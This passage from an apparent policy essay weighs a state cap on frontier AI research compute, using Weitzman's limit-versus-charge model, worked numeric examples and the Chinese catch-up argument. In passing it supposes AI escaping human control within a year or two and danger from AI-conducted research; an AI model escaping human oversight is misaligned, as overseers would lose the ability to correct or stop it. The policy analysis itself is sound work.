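Opponents can add that foreign developers would keep going. If Chinese models trail by about seven months, they could catch up during a year's delay in the United States, provided they kept their pace. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) responds to a similar argument that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less to steal. This is plausible for companies that follow closely, but the effect would shrink as they approached the frontier.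 Congress might also override the state. Newsweek reports that the draft Great American AI Act would block state laws on model development for three years.

Some critics see laws aimed at frontier companies as regulatory capture. Mowshowitz replies that SB 27 would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, which is partly right, since smaller rivals would be exempt. He would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he feared officials would carry it out badly or too aggressively. He supports it now because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

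On his reasoning, the case for a costly duty depends on how much harm one expects from each dangerous model. If the expected harm is $1 billion, an invented figure, a duty as costly as a month's delay is not worth its cost under any realistic threshold. If the expected harm is $100 billion, the same duty needs to prevent only about 1.3 percent of it under the new threshold, or 3.2 percent under the decayed one. People who expect AI to escape human control within a year or two will therefore think the cap is well worth its cost, while people who regard that as speculation will think it far too expensive. Better measurement of compute would not reduce this disagreement much.

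### A limit or a charge

If a state wants frontier research to use less compute, it can set a limit or charge for each unit used. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman showed how to choose between them when the regulator doesn't know what a reduction will cost. A limit fixes the size of the reduction but not its cost. With a charge, firms stop cutting when another cut would cost more than the charge, so the charge caps the cost of each cut but leaves the total reduction uncertain.

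Let k be how fast the cost of giving up another percentage point of research compute rises as a developer gives up more, and m how fast the benefit of another point falls. Let σ² be the variance of the regulator's error about the cost. In the simplest version of Weitzman's model,

advantage of a charge over a limit = σ²(k − m) / 2k²

A charge is better than a limit if k is larger than m, and worse if k is smaller. Suppose the regulator wants a cut of 20 points, k is 5, and the cost of a point is equally likely to be $10 million higher or lower than expected, so σ² is 100. A limit produces a cut of exactly 20 points. A charge produces a cut of 18 points if the cost is high and 22 if it is low. If m is 1, falling two points short matters little, and the charge is better by $8 million. If m is 20, falling two points short is dangerous, and the limit is better by $30 million.

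Supporters of a cap will say that AI resembles the second case, because danger may jump once companies devote enough compute to research that AI conducts by itself. This would be a strong argument if regulators knew roughly where the jump was, but nobody does. Suppose it is equally likely to be at any share of compute from zero to 100 percent. Each percentage point cut then lowers the chance of disaster by the same amount, so the benefit of cutting another point does not fall. That makes m zero, and the formula favours a charge.

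The formula assumes that errors about cost are unrelated to errors about benefit, but in AI research they probably go together, which favours the cap. If compute turns out to be unusually productive, giving it up costs a developer more and also prevents more danger. Under a charge, companies would then cut compute least when their research was most dangerous. The economist Robert Stavins showed in 1996 how much such a connection can matter. If every unexpected $10 million of cost in the example came with an unexpected $10 million of benefit, the charge's advantage of $8 million would become a disadvantage of $12 million.

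Weitzman's conditions therefore give the cap some support, but nobody has measured k, m or the connection between cost and benefit. His model also assumes that the government limits whatever does the harm, and research compute is only a proxy for that. If methods improve threefold a year, a company that has to halve its research compute could regain the same capability in less than eight months, though methods would improve more slowly if progress depended on the lost compute. A charge on research compute would have the same weakness. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below 10^25 FLOP. This would at least extend the cap to research on small models, which is where a developer under pressure to save compute is most likely to move its work.
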